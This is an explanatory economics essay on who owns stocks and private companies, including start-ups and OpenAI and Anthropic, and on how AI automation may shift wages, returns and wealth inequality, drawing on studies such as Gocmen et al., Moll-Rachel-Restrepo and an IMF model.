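If stocks return 6% and a safe account 2%, a saver who sees a yearly chance of just under 4% of being cheated out of her whole investment has enough reason to stay out of stocks. In Dutch and Italian survey data, less trusting people were less likely to own shares, and those who did own them held less. Rich people can be distrustful too, so distrust helps explain why some wealthy households own no stock, which a fixed cost of investing cannot. But its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors, such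 as education, which tends to go with trust. Briggs and colleagues found that lottery wins raised stock ownership more among graduates than among others (22 percentage points against 11), and could not rule out that trust explained some of the difference.

Financial knowledge also varies between groups. The Philadelphia Fed asked people whether a single company's stock is usually safer than a stock fund. It isn't, because one company can fail. About 57% of college graduates answered correctly, compared with 32% of people without a degree. More than half of women said they did not know. Among people who owned no stock, Black respondents were more likely than White respondents to say that they did not understand the market (44% against 35%) and less likely to blame a lack of money (36% against 48%), although the typical Black family has far less wealth than the typical White family.

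Studies from the Netherlands, France and China, reviewed in Filippin (2026), *Who's in?*, link financial knowledge to stock ownership. In the Chinese study, one extra point on a test of advanced knowledge was associated with a probability of owning shares that was 12 percentage points higher. But people also learn about shares by owning them, so this correlation probably overstates how much a course in personal finance could raise stock ownership.

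Filippin has studied a simpler product, the bonds reserved for households that the Italian government began selling in 2012, which people could buy through their online bank. Households with a little financial knowledge responded more than those with none or a lot. However, some of the money seems to have come out of stocks. An easy product can bring cautious people into a market other than the stock market.

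### No plan at work

Most Americans who own stock had an employer's help in overcoming these obstacles. Workers with a 401(k) fill in a form or are enrolled automatically, and their employer deducts the contributions from their pay. Without a plan like this, workers have to open an account, choose a fund and keep paying in.

*Funds Democratize Investing in the United States*, from the Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade association, reports that the number of households owning funds rose from 50.6 million to 76 million in the two decades to 2025. Workplace plans were the main way households came to own funds. The institute also reports that 73% of households with mutual funds, and 84% of those under 50, hold some through an employer's plan.

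People who start investing on their own often buy individual stocks, which are riskier than funds. InvestmentNews' *Most lower-income Americans now investing in capital markets, study reveals* describes a survey of low- and moderate-income Americans in which 69% of newer investors held individual stocks and only about a third held funds. These investors count as stock owners, but a single company's failure could wipe out much of what they have invested.

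### More owners, most of them with small holdings

The participation rate is the share of households that own any stock, however much they own. Beren (2026) reported in *58% of Americans Own Stocks* that it rose from 53% of families in 2019 to 58% in 2022. By 2025 it had slipped to 56%. Only 19% of families held shares directly that year, so 37%, about two-thirds of owners, had stock only through funds, retirement accounts or other managed accounts.

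The holdings at the bottom are small. In 2022 the median for families in the lower half that owned any stock was $12,600.

Meanwhile the bottom half's share of all stock has stayed at about 1%, and that of the top 1% has risen from 42% in 1990 to roughly half, according to Sherwood News' *America's top 1% now holds nearly a third of household wealth*. Participation can rise without changing the bottom half's share much. If a tenth of the bottom half, 6.8 million households, each bought their first $5,000 of shares, the participation rate would rise by five points, as much as it did between 2019 and 2022. But the new owners would hold $34 billion between them, or 0.05% of the $64 trillion of stock that households own. Raising the bottom half's share from 1% to 2% would take another $640 billion, or about $9,400 for each household in the bottom half.

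### Automatic enrolment

Automatic enrolment is the best-known attempt to get more people saving. The employer signs new staff up for the retirement plan and deducts a set percentage of their pay unless they opt out. A 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of recent hires participated at a large American company that had made this change, compared with 49% of similar employees who had had to sign up themselves.

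But most of the newcomers kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund, a money market fund, which holds no stock. Since 2007, federal rules have encouraged employers to default to a fund that mixes stocks and bonds, so a worker who does nothing today usually ends up owning stock.

Part of the early gap in participation also closes without automatic enrolment, because many workers eventually join on their own. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, charts participation among workers hired before one switch to automatic enrolment. About 25% were in the plan after one month, 55% after two and 80% after 20 months.

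Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tried to estimate how much automatic saving policies add to people's savings over a whole career. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They calculated the savings each person had left after leaving the firm, assuming a 5% annual return, and converted the result into a constant percentage of pay. To extend this to a whole career, they assumed that people would behave the same way in every later job.

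Measured with the methods of the early research, the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of pay. With everything counted, the gain was 0.6% of pay. For someone earning $50,000 a year for 35 years, at a 5% return, the first figure would mean about $117,000 extra at retirement and the second about $27,000.

Employees who had to sign up for a retirement plan themselves raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. Only about 40% of employees accepted the first yearly increase, compared with the 85% that earlier researchers had assumed. Many left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. People who changed jobs cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts, usually paying a tax penalty. Cash-outs affect automatically enrolled employees more because they are more likely to leave with small balances, which people tend to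 cash out.

The sample is small, with only nine firms, whose plans made the change between 2005 and 2011. When Choi and colleagues substituted the higher acceptance rates that the fund manager Vanguard reports for its own plans, the gain from combining automatic enrolment with yearly increases rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of pay, still far below the early estimates. Low earners, who have the least saved otherwise, may benefit more than the average, but some of them borrow to cover the contributions. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that extra unsecured debt offsets about 20% of the new pension savings.

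They see changing jobs as the weak point of the American system. They suggest making it harder to withdraw money left with a former employer, and carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next job. Britain has had more success in raising contributions. It enrols workers nationally, and when the minimum contribution went from 2% of pay to 5% and then 8%, the number opting out did not rise significantly. Workers who opt out lose their employer's contribution, which rose at the same time.

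American law is slowly moving the same way. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol workers automatically, and ten states have passed laws requiring employers without such a plan to enrol staff in an individual retirement account. Plans that existed before the Act are exempt, and so far only 40% of private-industry workers in savings plans are in one with automatic enrolment.

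### The Saver's Match

The same Act created the Saver's Match, a federal payment into the retirement accounts of people on low and moderate incomes. In August 2026, the federal tax agency, the IRS (2026), confirmed that the match begins in 2027 and announced that it intends to propose detailed rules. According to *Departments Release Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations for Saver's Match Contributions* (2026), from IFEBP, an association for benefit-plan managers, the government will add up to 50 cents for each dollar saved, on the first $2,000 a year, so a person can receive at most $1,000 a year.

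The match percentage shrinks as income rises. A single person with $30,000 would get 19%, or $380 on $2,000 of saving, according to Thomson Reuters' *Guidance on New Saver's Match Program Issued*. The renter, who takes home $50,000, would get nothing. Savers will claim the match on a form filed with their tax return, so the first payments should arrive in 2028. The Treasury is due to open a website, TrumpIRA.gov, by 1 January 2027 to help workers without a plan at their job.

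The match gives savers an immediate return of 50%, which is better than any that stocks can offer and removes the doubt about whether saving is worthwhile. It also helps people who owe no income tax, which the tax credit it replaces did not. But savers have to contribute the first $2,000 themselves, then file a return and claim the money. People who could not cover a $400 bill are the least likely to manage this. The match will also make them shareholders only if the account invests the money in a fund that holds stock.

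## Why wealthier households earn higher returns

Households that own assets earn very different returns on them. Over 30 years, a dollar grows to $2.43 at 3% a year and to $7.61 at 7%. If richer families reliably earn the higher rate, the gap between their wealth and everyone else's widens even when both groups save the same share of their income.

The best evidence on how returns vary with wealth comes from Norway and Sweden, where wealth taxes produced yearly records of what each resident owned, like those used in the Swedish lottery study. Surveys are a poor guide to returns because they record what people own but seldom how much it earned.

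### Norway and Sweden

Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso, Davide Malacrino and Luigi Pistaferri analysed twelve years of Norwegian tax records, from 2004 to 2015, in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020). For each person and year they calculated

$$r=\frac{\text{income from assets}+\text{price gains}-\text{interest on debts}}{\text{total assets}}$$

People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Debt accounts for much of the gap. Suppose the renter's share fund earns 6%, her bank account pays 1%, and she pays 12% on her $9,000 of debt. She earns $1,240 and pays $1,080 in interest, which leaves $160 on assets of $33,000, a return of 0.5%. Without the debt, her return would be 3.8%. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared financial assets alone, the gap between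 the same two percentiles was about 3 points.

Returns also varied widely among people who held the same kind of asset, and those who did well in one year tended to do well in later ones. Fagereng and colleagues attribute part of this persistence to lasting differences in how much risk people take and how much they have to invest, and the rest to financial knowledge and talent for running a business.

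Laurent Bach, Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini reached a more deflating answer in *Rich Pickings?* (2020). They used Swedish records from 2000 to 2007 that list the individual shares and funds households owned. Actual returns over so few years depend heavily on luck, so they estimated what each portfolio should earn on average, based on how strongly its holdings rise and fall with the market. Economists call this systematic risk. Investors expect extra return for bearing it because they can't remove it by spreading their money across more companies.

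Expected returns rose with wealth across the whole distribution. Households in the top 0.01% could expect to beat the safe interest rate by about as much as the overall stock market does. In an earlier version of the paper, the top 1% could expect to earn about 4 percentage points a year more on their financial assets than the median household, and risk explained nearly all of the difference.

The Norwegian and Swedish findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian figures are the returns people received, including luck and the cost of debt, while the Swedish ones are estimates of the returns people could expect. But the findings imply different remedies. If the rich earn more because they hold more shares, a poorer saver can get the same rate from an index fund, provided she can bear the losses. An index fund won't close the gap if the extra return comes from skill or from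 deals she cannot join.

Some of the link between wealth and returns also arises because people who have earned very high returns over the past decade are likely to be rich as a result.

In the United States, the pattern extends beyond shares. People with higher incomes tend to earn more on their homes because they live in the cities where prices have climbed fastest, according to Equitable Growth's *New research finds capital gains are highly concentrated and hardly taxed*. Their private businesses also sell at a premium because they tend to be larger, easier to sell and in industries that investors like.

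### What a rising stock market does to top wealth shares

Matthieu Gomez found in *Asset Prices and Wealth Inequality* that the richest Americans' share of wealth rises after the stock market does well, because they keep more of their wealth in stocks than other people do.

In mid-2026, according to Federal Reserve figures, the top 0.1% had 58% of their net worth in stock, compared with about 19% for the next 40% (assuming 60% of their retirement money was in shares) and about 39% for all households. If share prices rise by 10% and nothing else changes, the top 0.1% become 5.8% richer, the next 40% become 1.9% richer, and the top group's share of all wealth rises from 15% to about 15.3%. This requires no skill or special access, and a 10% fall would reverse it.

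In a later paper, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (2023), Gomez studied the Forbes 400. Roughly half of the growth in the group's share of wealth since the early 1980s came from new fortunes overtaking old ones. Most newcomers to the list got there by owning a large piece of one company, usually from before it was public.

### The accredited investor rule

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and publish detailed accounts. Start-ups avoid this expense by selling to accredited investors, whom the law presumes can look after themselves. People qualify if they have a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse and excluding their main home, or if they earned more than $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 for a couple). Since 2020, people with certain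 financial licences have also qualified, regardless of wealth or income.

Under the usual exemption, a company may also sell to as many as 35 people who are not accredited. The limit is so low that start-ups have generally left them out, as Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal note in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (2026). Crowdfunding, in which a company raises small sums from many people online, is the main exception.

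The renter falls far short on both tests. The founder's $150,000 salary is also too low, but his shares put him far above the wealth threshold, so he is accredited. The rule uses income and wealth as proxies for judgement. A retired dentist with $1.1 million in a brokerage account may therefore buy into an AI start-up, while an engineer who earns $180,000 building AI systems may not unless she has enough savings or passes an exam.

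The accredited investor thresholds of $1 million in net worth or $200,000 in income date from 1982, and nobody has adjusted them for inflation. SEC staff estimated that the share of households that qualify rose from 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022. Reformers want to admit more, but households that qualify can invest in a private company only if they are offered the chance.

### How venture funds choose their investors

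Most outside money for start-ups comes through venture capital funds. The managers, called general partners, raise a fixed sum from investors called limited partners, buy stakes in perhaps 20 to 40 young companies, and pay out the proceeds over ten years or more. They typically charge 2% of the fund a year and keep 20% of the profit.

The law lets a private fund avoid the rules for mutual funds if it has no more than 100 investors (250 for a small venture fund). It can admit many more if each is a "qualified purchaser", which for an individual means having at least $5 million in investments. Because places are limited, managers have little reason to accept someone with $50,000 to invest. They prefer university endowments, pension funds and foundations, which invest large sums, do not ask for the money back early and return for the next fund. The most successful funds have more willing investors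 than they need and usually offer places to existing ones first.

Individuals find start-ups to invest in mostly through people they know. A founder who has sold a company hears about his former colleagues' start-ups before any fund does, and they may want his advice as much as his money. In the data that Gocmen and colleagues use, about 95% of the money that wealthy Americans put into start-ups went directly into companies rather than through funds.

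### What wealthy people earned on start-ups

Gocmen and colleagues tried to measure what this access is worth, mainly using PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals. Wealthy Americans' investments in start-ups rose from $0.4 billion in 2004 to $15 billion in 2022, and their share of all the money American start-ups raised grew from 2% to 6%. By the end of 2022 these holdings were worth $327 billion, almost double what the same money would have been worth in the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies.

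A private company's price is set only when someone invests in it. Suppose an investor buys into two start-ups, each worth $10 million. One later raises money at a $50 million valuation, and the other never raises money again. A database that records only new prices would show a fivefold gain and leave the second company out of the average, an error called survivorship bias. To correct for this, Gocmen and colleagues count known bankruptcies as total losses and estimate the missing prices with a statistical model that accounts for better companies being more likely to raise money. Wealthy investors still earned higher returns when the researchers also marked down start-ups valued above $1 billion, whose headline valuations tend to be too high because the last investors to buy often get better terms than other shareholders.

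The median investor earned about nothing in a typical year, and those at or below the 20th percentile consistently lost money. Investors at the 95th percentile often more than doubled their money.

Part of the average gain was compensation for risk, since wealthy people's start-up holdings moved about 1.4 times as much as the stock market. After adjusting for this, Gocmen and colleagues estimate an extra return of 8.6% a month. That compounds to about 170% a year, which cannot be what investors actually earned. The estimate gives more weight to companies that raised more money, and the best performers raised the most, so it relies on winners that nobody could have identified in advance. The comparison in dollars is a better guide to what investors earned.

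They also found that an investor who ranked ten percentiles higher than another in one year ranked about four percentiles higher the next year. They take this as a sign of skill. Skill may explain part of it, but when a company raises money only every two or three years, its price in between is an estimate. If those estimates change gradually, one year's return could resemble the next even without skill.

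### A tax exemption for start-up shares

The tax code helped wealthy investors. In 1993 Congress exempted half of the gain on qualified small business stock (QSBS) from federal tax, usually up to $10 million per company. Investors had to hold the shares for five years and buy them from a company that had never had more than $50 million in assets. Many service businesses, such as law and medical practices, did not qualify.

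For years the exemption was worth almost nothing. Half the gain was exempt, but the other half was taxed at 28%, so the tax came to 14% of the whole gain, while the ordinary rate on long-term gains had fallen to 15%. After the financial crisis Congress raised the exempt share to 75% in 2009 and 100% in 2010, and made the full exemption permanent in 2015. In 2025 it raised the limits for new shares to $15 million of gain and $75 million of company assets. If the founder in the earlier example got his shares when his company was small, he could sell $10 million of them free of federal tax, saving about $2.4 million at the top rate.

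Gocmen and colleagues compared 7,832 companies that were eligible for the exemption in 2008 with 6,392 that were not. After the change, eligible companies became 2.7 percentage points more likely to raise money from a wealthy American in a given year, compared with 4.3% before. They also became 5.2 points more likely to remain private, mostly because fewer were taken over. Fewer stock market listings accounted for only 0.9 points. Employment at these companies did not change measurably, although Congress had hoped the exemption would create jobs.

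People who already owned shares in companies eligible for the exemption gained as new money arrived. Those companies' valuations rose by about 22% relative to other companies, and the existing shareholders then put about 21% more into start-ups. Gocmen and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between private markets and inequality, but the exemption explains only about 12% of the growth in wealthy people's start-up investments.

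### How 14% became 26%

The wealth share of the richest 0.5% of Americans rose from about 22% in 2010 to a little over 23% in 2022. In a widely quoted result, Gocmen and colleagues recalculated everyone's wealth as if the money invested in start-ups had earned the return on the Nasdaq 100. On PitchBook's own figures, the top group's share would have grown by 6.5% instead of 6.8%, so the extra returns on start-ups account for about 5% of the growth.

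The 26% estimate includes an adjustment for deals that PitchBook does not record. Between 2012 and 2022 taxpayers claimed $152 billion in QSBS exemptions, but the deals in PitchBook would have justified only $28 billion. Gocmen and colleagues therefore multiplied all the gains by the ratio of the two, about 5.4. With these larger gains, the top group's share would have grown by only 5.0% without the extra returns, so the extra returns account for 26% of the growth. That is about 0.4 of a percentage point of the share itself, compared with less than 0.1 for the 5% estimate before the adjustment.

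In July 2025 Gocmen and colleagues gave a figure of 14%, which they also attributed to excess returns, but it measured how much less the share would have grown if the investors had made no gains on start-ups at all. In the same version, the effect was 9% if their money had gone into a Nasdaq index instead. The like-for-like estimate therefore fell from 9% to 5% as the researchers revised their methods, and the multiplication then raised it to 26%. The same three economists also changed their estimate of how much start-up investment had widened the income gap between wealthy people and everyone else. It was 6.0% in April 2025 (Mittal, Gocmen and Martinez-Toledano, 2025), 7.2% in July, and 1% in 2026, with a different design.

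The multiplier of 5.4 is the weakest part of the calculation, and it is probably too high. Founders and employees can claim the exemption on shares they received for their work, and those gains don't measure returns to outside investors. Families can also give shares to relatives and trusts, each with its own $10 million limit, so people claim more than a list of deals would suggest. PitchBook probably misses small deals more often than large ones, in which case multiplying everything by 5.4 inflates the largest gains the most.

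Gocmen and colleagues reply that the effect would disappear only if PitchBook were missing $1.8 trillion of wealthy people's investments, 16 times what it records. This is a good argument that the effect is above zero, but not that it is 26%. The true figure is probably between 5% and 26%, and the objections to the multiplier make the lower half of that range more likely.

The result also depends on the years studied. In 2023, start-ups did much worse than the Nasdaq 100. If wealthy investors had fared that badly every year, their start-up holdings would have slowed the growth of the top group's share, by 11% with the multiplier.

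### Simulating exclusive access

Start-ups that wealthy individuals finance are only part of the private economy. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026) ask in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* how much it matters that new inventions increasingly belong to companies that most people cannot invest in.

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist began by estimating the value of patents. A listed company's share price tends to rise when it receives a patent, and the rise gives an estimate of what the patent is worth. For private companies, which have no share price, they estimated the value of patents from features such as how often later patents cite them. After subtracting research spending, they found that private companies' share of the value of corporate innovation rose from 16.5% in 1979 to 38.9% in 2015. The value of all corporate innovation averaged about 2.2% of household wealth a year.

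In their model everyone earns a common return, and only the richest 1% also receive the value that private companies create. The extra yearly return for the top 1% is

$$\Delta=(1-\tau)\,\frac{e\,V}{W}\cdot\frac{1}{s}$$

where *V* is the value of innovation that year, *W* is total household wealth, *e* is private companies' share of the innovation, *τ* is the capital gains tax rate and *s* is the top 1%'s share of wealth. In recent decades private innovation after tax has been worth around 1% of all household wealth a year. If a group with a third of the wealth receives all of it, the group's return rises by about 3 points a year.

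They set the model to match the top 1%'s share of wealth in 1979, then ran it to 2015 using the later data on innovation, taxes and growth.

| | Top 1% share in 2015 | Rise since 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 35.8% | 12.6 points |
| Only the top 1% can invest in private companies | 32.0% | 8.8 points |
| Wider access: the top 10%, on reduced terms below the top 1% | 29.6% | 6.4 points |
| Access for anyone with over $1 million, never adjusted for inflation | 27.5% | 4.3 points |
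| Only the top 1% have access, but private companies' share of innovation stays at its 1979 level | 27.3% | 4.1 points |
| Everyone earns the same return | 24.2% | 1.0 point |

Exclusive access accounts for the difference between 8.8 points and 1.0. The run that produces 4.1 points keeps exclusive access and removes only the shift of innovation towards private companies.

Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist fitted the model only to 1979, so the later rise is a fair test of it, and the model does better than one with equal returns. The result also holds under other assumptions about luck. They assume that a person's wealth swings by 30% a year for reasons unrelated to the market, a little above the 25% that Bach and colleagues found for rich Swedes. The model's rise is 10.4 points if the swings are 20% and 7.2 points if they are 40%.

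A bigger problem is that the main simulation gives all of the private companies' gains to the top 1%. Wealthy individuals supplied only 6% of the money that start-ups raised in 2022. Funds and other institutions supplied most of the rest, and part of their gains goes to pension members and universities. Founders also keep large stakes that they never paid for in cash, so the top 1%'s true share of the gains is far above 6%, though still well below 100%. Even the simulation with wider access gives nothing to pension funds.

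The patent values are also uncertain. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist estimate private companies' research spending by subtracting listed companies' spending from a national total. But listed companies' accounts include research abroad, which the national total is meant to exclude, so the subtraction probably understates private companies' research spending and overstates the value of their innovation. Patents may also be a poor measure for AI companies, which depend heavily on trade secrets, scarce staff and computing power. The data end in 2015, before any of today's leading AI models existed.

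Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist's finding on the accredited investor rule is more useful for policy. In their model, if the threshold had stayed fixed at $1 million, so many households would have qualified through inflation that the top 1%'s share would have risen by only 4.3 points. Since the actual rise was three times that, they conclude that the SEC's rule is not what keeps most people out. This is an inference from how well the model fits, and other causes of inequality could also explain the gap. But it is consistent with the SEC's count, in which nearly a fifth of households already qualify.

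### Venture returns after fees

Private investing has disappointed most people who get in. In *Private Equity Performance* (2014), Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan found that American venture funds started in the 1990s beat the stock market on average after fees, but those started in the 2000s fell short of it. The Kauffman Foundation, an American charity that had invested in venture funds for 20 years, reported in 2012 that 62 of its 100 funds had done no better after fees than the stock market would have.

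Fees explain a good part of this. Suppose an investor commits $1 million to a venture fund that charges 2% a year for ten years. The managers take $200,000 in fees and invest $800,000. If they triple it, the fund has $2.4 million, a profit of $1.4 million, and they keep 20% of the profit, or $280,000. The investor gets $2.12 million. An index fund that grew by 8% a year would have turned $1 million into $2.16 million. So the managers must roughly triple the money they invest to match the index fund. This comparison slightly understates the venture fund's performance, because investors hand over their money over several years rather than all at the start.

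Fund returns also vary widely around the average, because a handful of companies produce most of the profit and only some funds own them. Wealthy individuals in the PitchBook data avoided most fees by investing directly, over a period that ended soon after a record boom. A small investor who buys a venture product through a broker would pay the fees and would be unlikely to get into the best deals. Gocmen and colleagues also argue that wider access reduces inequality only if new investors get the same deals on the same terms.

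### Who owned OpenAI and Anthropic while they were private

The leading AI companies had an unusual mix of owners because they needed more money than venture funds could provide. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, turned its business into a more conventional company. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls it, held about 26%. Microsoft, its largest outside backer, held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares in the conversion, which is rare for a co-founder. That month, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

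Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seven co-founders, and Forbes estimated in 2025 that each owned roughly 2%. Google owned about 14%, according to court filings that year, and Amazon had invested $8 billion for a minority stake. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion from many investors, including the venture firm Lightspeed, the asset manager ICONIQ, which manages the wealth of many technology executives, and state investment funds from Singapore and Qatar.

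Ordinary people had some stake in that round too. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan took part. Like other defined-benefit pensions, it passes on little of any gain to its members, though good returns can mean lower contributions or fuller protection against inflation. Fidelity and T. Rowe Price also took part, and both run mutual funds that anyone can buy. But SEC rules limit hard-to-sell assets to 15% of a mutual fund, and most funds hold far less in private companies.

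The most common route was through the listed technology companies. At the $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, or about 3% of Microsoft's market value of $4 trillion. Microsoft made up about 6.5% of the S&P 500, so about $1,300 of the renter's $20,000 was in Microsoft, and about $45 of that was in effect in OpenAI. She also held a stake in Anthropic worth less than $20 through Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

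If both AI companies had doubled in value and nothing else had changed, her account would have gained about $60, or 0.3%. An Anthropic co-founder who owned 2% of the company would have gained about $3.7 billion.

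## What AI growth does to wages, profits and asset prices

That $60 gain was for a case where two AI companies doubled in value and nothing else changed. If AI transforms the economy, it will also change the renter's pay, other companies' profits, interest rates and house prices. Economists usually start with how a country's income divides between work and ownership.

### The labour share

The labour share is the fraction of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. In American business outside farming, the labour share was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures quoted in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026). In 2000 it was above 60%. These businesses produce about three-quarters of American output, so each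 percentage point is worth more than $200 billion a year.

Most of that fall came before today's AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that housing and markups (the margins companies charge above their costs) explain much of the measured rise in the capital share. The official business figures leave out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, so markups matter more than housing in those figures. According to the same paper, the national data offer mixed evidence that AI is already displacing workers.

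### How easily capital replaces labour

What happens to the labour share as a country adds machines depends on how easily companies can use them in place of people. Economists describe this with a production function, which gives the output *Y* that an economy gets from its capital *K* and its labour *L*:

$$Y=A\left[aK^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}+(1-a)L^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\right]^{\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}}$$

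*A* is overall productivity and *a* is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution, *ε*, measures how readily companies switch. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and companies respond by using 2% more machines per worker, *ε* is 2. When competition makes companies pay each input what its last unit adds to output, income divides as follows:

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}$$

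When the elasticity is below 1, the exponent is negative, so extra capital per worker shrinks capital's share of income. Above 1, extra capital raises that share, and at exactly 1 the share stays the same. The table shows the effect of quadrupling capital per worker when capital starts with 40% of income.

| | *ε* = 0.5 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +43% | +74% | +96% |
| Wages | +104% | +74% | +40% |
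| Total capital income | −49% | +74% | +180% |
| Capital share afterwards | 14% | 40% | 57% |

Wages rise in every column, because workers with more equipment produce more. But with an elasticity of 0.5, the owners quadruple their capital and end up with half the income, because machines are worth little without enough people to run them.

Most of the evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But those studies cover 1961 to 2017, and AI could change the elasticity.

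### When machines take over tasks

The table shows only the effect of adding more machines of the existing kind. Automation changes what machines can do, so it can lower wages. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard way of modelling this, which treats production as a long list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines.

Suppose people do 60% of the work in hospital billing, measured by value, and AI reduces this to 50%. The billing workers' share of the industry's income falls by a sixth. In the simplest version of the model, the whole economy's output has to grow by 20% to keep their pay the same. If it grows by 11%, their pay falls by about 7.5%.

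Earlier models assumed that savers would supply any amount of capital at a fixed long-run return. If automation raised the return, people would save more until it fell back. In these models, owners of capital got no lasting increase in their return per dollar, and workers as a group received the whole productivity gain.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, dropped that assumption. In their model, families sometimes lose their fortunes, through a failed business, say, or heirs who spend everything. Somebody then has to build up new capital out of wages, and people do this only if the return is high enough. The long-run return to wealth is

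$$r=\rho+p\,\theta\,\alpha$$

where *ρ* measures how impatient savers are, *p* is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, *θ* is how strongly people prefer steady consumption, and *α* is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises *α*, so it raises the return. Families who keep their wealth then grow richer faster, which widens the gap at the top.

Moll and colleagues used the rise in the US capital share between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5% to 43%, as an input to their model. They assumed that machines did the automated tasks 30% more cheaply than people, which raised overall productivity by only 2.5%. In the model, output rose by 11% in the long run and the return to wealth rose from 6.5% to 7.2%, while the average wage fell by 1%.

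Wages can fall while output rises because a productivity gain is divided between workers and owners of capital. By Moll and colleagues' accounting, a 10% rise in the cost of using capital (about one percentage point) would more than absorb the 2.5% productivity gain. If the return on capital had stayed fixed, the average wage would have risen by nearly 4%. The fall in wages therefore depends on a small productivity gain and on savers demanding a higher return before they supply more capital. AI that cut costs much more, with the same rise in returns, would allow wages to grow.

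Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' whole portfolios has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since 1980. The interest rate on US government bonds has fallen over the same period, which seems to contradict the model, but they argue that government bonds are the wrong measure.

### When AI replaces high earners

Past automation mostly replaced routine work, much of it badly paid, whereas AI can do many of the tasks of lawyers, analysts and programmers, who earn more and own more shares. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund study by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), examines how that difference affects inequality.

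Rockall and colleagues used data on 28,588 British employees from a national wealth survey carried out between 2016 and 2020. About 60% of workers near the 90th percentile of income had jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, against 15% near the 10th percentile. They then put these people's jobs and portfolios into a version of Moll and colleagues' model. The table shows changes in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 100, when one person has everything.

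| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, 2014–2048 | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI that also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, with companies choosing how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

In the second row, well-paid workers lose wages to AI and low-paid workers gain from a more productive economy, so wages become more equal. But the highest earners also own shares and other assets whose returns rise, and their extra capital income exceeds their lost pay. The last row is more extreme because companies save more by replacing a well-paid worker than a low-paid one, so they adopt more AI.

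In the second and third rows, Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI raises the capital share by 5.5 points, the same rise they use for earlier automation. In the last row, they assumed that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80%, as the price of industrial robots did. Workers in the model cannot change occupation or become unemployed. Only a tenth of households in the model can invest in company capital, which probably overstates the rise in wealth inequality a little, since many British employees now own some shares through workplace pensions.

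*Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, a study by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) with the Department of Finance, finds that income inequality is likely to rise in any AI adoption scenario, as some people lose their jobs while others receive higher wages and more capital income. This result may be gloomier than estimates that leave out unemployment because it includes job losses. Wages become more equal if a lawyer's pay falls by a fifth, but incomes can still become less equal if a clerk loses her job.

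Rockall and colleagues also simulated a 15% tax on capital. It cut the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but reduced output by 26.9%, more than AI had added. A loss that large is hard to believe, and it suggests that companies in the model react far too strongly to the cost of capital.

### Automation that makes a country poorer

In both of those models, automation raises output. Bayraktar, in a paper that first appeared in May 2026, examines when it might not. The title calls markets "incomplete" because households cannot buy insurance against their skills losing value and can only save as a precaution. In the model, high-skilled and low-skilled households earn, save and sometimes move between the two groups, and companies choose how much to automate.

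Bayraktar, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, ran the model under two sets of assumptions and compared each with the same economy without automation.

| | Adverse case | Productivity-led case |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 78% of the no-automation level | 144% |
| Capital | 80% | 163% |
| Household consumption | 49% | 118% |

Companies in the adverse case automate even though the country ends up poorer, because each one counts only its own savings on wages. The wider losses come from the combined assumptions that automation takes over much of the work of low-skilled households, makes existing equipment obsolete and pushes workers out of the high-skilled group. Even in the productivity-led case, low-skilled households with little wealth consume about 17% less than they would without automation, because their wages fall and they own too little to make up for it.

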